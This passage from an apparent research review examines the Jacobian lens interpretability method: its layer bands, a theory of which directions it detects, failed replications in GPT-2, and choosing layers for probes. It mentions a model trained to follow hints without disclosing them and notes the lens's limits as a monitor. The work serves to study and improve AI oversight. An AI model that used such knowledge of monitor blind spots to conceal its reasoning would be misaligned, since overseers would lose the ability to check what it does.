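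In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The top words in the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" over successive layers, although none of these words appeared in the output.

They also tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the lens direction for that item with the direction for another, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split each of several ordinary concept vectors into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for changes of the same size along the remainder.

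But the model also uses a lot of information that the lens doesn't show. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The lens also has directions only for concepts that fit into a single token. A harmless readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is doing nothing harmful.

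### Three bands of layers

To find out where the readouts are meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measurement | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout contains the model's actual next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
| Readout favours a few tokens strongly | No | Yes | Less so |
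| Top word stays the same at neighbouring tokens | About as often as chance | Much more often | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensions that the lens directions span | Few | Most of the residual stream | Slightly more |

The three regions are called sensory, workspace and motor. The measured layers are about four percentage points of depth apart, so the boundaries between regions cannot be more precise than that. In some models the changes were more gradual. If the same proportions held in a 32-layer model, the workspace region would run from about layer 12 to layer 29.

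Part of this pattern follows from how the lens works. A change to a token's final state cannot affect any other token, because no attention layers remain. At the last layer, $J_\ell$ is therefore a multiple of the identity, and the readout is the model's own next-token prediction. Since the readouts must shift towards the next token by the last layer, the finding is that they shift so late.

The early band is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might miss content that is already present in the early layers, so they ran a test that doesn't depend on it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' starting vectors. In early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.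 This suggests that something in the model itself changes around the boundary, though the test covered only country names.

An analysis of Gemma 4 31B found a similar boundary but raised doubts about what the early block means. Lens directions looked similar across the early layers, but the strongest ones mostly added tiny amounts of probability to tokens that hardly ever occur. The similarity seems to come from how the analysis measures influence and may reveal little about the model's computation.

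### Why the lens finds some directions and not others

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain what survives the averaging. For a push along a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the lens's response is

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the push's effect at the last layer. It is large for directions that grow over the layers. Its logarithm divided by the number of remaining layers is an effective finite-time Lyapunov exponent. The factor $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the effects on different later tokens agree in direction, and $\rho_c$ measures the same agreement across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1.

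Suppose a push along one direction always triples in size, but ends up pointing one way in 60% of contexts and the opposite way in the rest. Its average effect is only 0.6 times the original push. A push along another direction grows to 1.2 times its original size and always points the same way, so its average effect is 1.2. The lens ranks the second direction higher, although the first has a larger effect in every context.

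Ostrow and colleagues checked this at the middle layer of four open models. The directions the lens favoured were consistently more coherent than random ones. They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which they could adjust each factor separately. The lens ranked the directions in the predicted order in almost every run.

The theory explains several of the lens's limitations. A property will be hard to see if its effect reverses with context or changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens for faster changes, which could help monitor grammar, for example. They also prove that a direction selected by the lens may account for any share of the variance in the model's states. Entropy and similar compression measures depend on those shares, so we can't use them to determine where the lens will work.

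The theory doesn't predict where the middle band begins or ends, and its tests covered only one layer of each language model. A band could arise from two effects. A push in an early layer passes through many layers that may respond differently in each context, which would lower $\rho_c$. A push near the end has few layers left in which to grow or reach other tokens. The band's position would depend on how quickly each factor changes with depth. Measuring all three factors at every layer of an open model would show whether $\rho_c$ rises where the readouts become meaningful.

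### Replications

An attempt to reproduce the lens's advantage over the logit lens failed in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. Computing the Jacobians from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

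This score favours the logit lens, because the Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the next token. In Claude, too, the Jacobian lens rarely did so before the last few layers. But the test also scored predictions of later tokens, which is closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose, and it still did worse than the logit lens. In GPT-2 medium, the gap tended to widen for tokens further ahead.

Model size may explain more. Small models probably do little silent multi-step reasoning, so there may be few intermediate results like "nine" for the lens to find, and neither score tested for them. A lack of data probably didn't cause the failure in GPT-2, since other researchers reproduced several of the original results in Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 short prompts. The logit lens also works unusually well in GPT-2. Tokens at the start of a text can have extreme states that distort the average. Leaving out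 the first 32 tokens improved the average rank in GPT-2 small's early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did far better.

A lens that reveals interesting words won't necessarily work well as an alarm. One test used a version of Qwen2.5 7B that followed hints without mentioning them. The Jacobian lens detected this with a score of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only word frequencies in the transcript. The difference of 0.056 was smaller than the margin the test had set in advance.

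### Has a depth profile ever chosen the layer in advance?

Poulis and colleagues report that earlier studies chose which layer to probe by the separation between classes, which is the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each group. One of these studies, by Bürger and colleagues (2024), read layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and found two truth directions, a general one and one that reversed for negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues looked at every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found that layer 12 was in the middle of a transition. The reversing direction explained almost four times as much of the truth-related variance as the general one at layer 7. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction explained more in later layers.

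The profile therefore pointed to a usable layer, but a later layer would probably have needed only one direction. The profile's peak also varied between tasks. More encouragingly, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* found that separation levelled off where its probes worked best. But computing separation requires the same labelled examples as training a probe.

Label-free profiles have a weaker record. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares clustering with probe accuracy in image models and notes that a probe can separate classes even where the data form no clusters. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) selects layers partly by how evenly their representations spread out, but also by how well a labelled probe fits. Compression was only one of the reasons for choosing layer 10 in the DNA model Evo.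 None of these studies used token clustering as the particle models describe it.

Researchers have used Jacobian profiles to guide where they apply the lens itself. For example, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it in layers 19 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. But four of the six best probe layers for that model in the table above come before layer 19. Gurnee and colleagues' band from 38 to 92 agrees closely with the 40–90% range for hallucination probes, but it covers more than half the stack, so it does little to narrow the search. To show that the lens helps, someone would have to choose a layer from the lens alone and compare it with the middle layer on new data.

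Such a prediction is also less useful for monitoring than for steering, because a single run of the model provides the states at every layer. Sweeping 32 layers means training 32 small probes on the same recorded data. A reasonable monitor could use probes at about six layers between 30% and 90% of depth, tested on kinds of data they were not trained on. Theory could contribute more by predicting which readable properties the model will use, because testing that by intervention takes a separate run for every layer and property.
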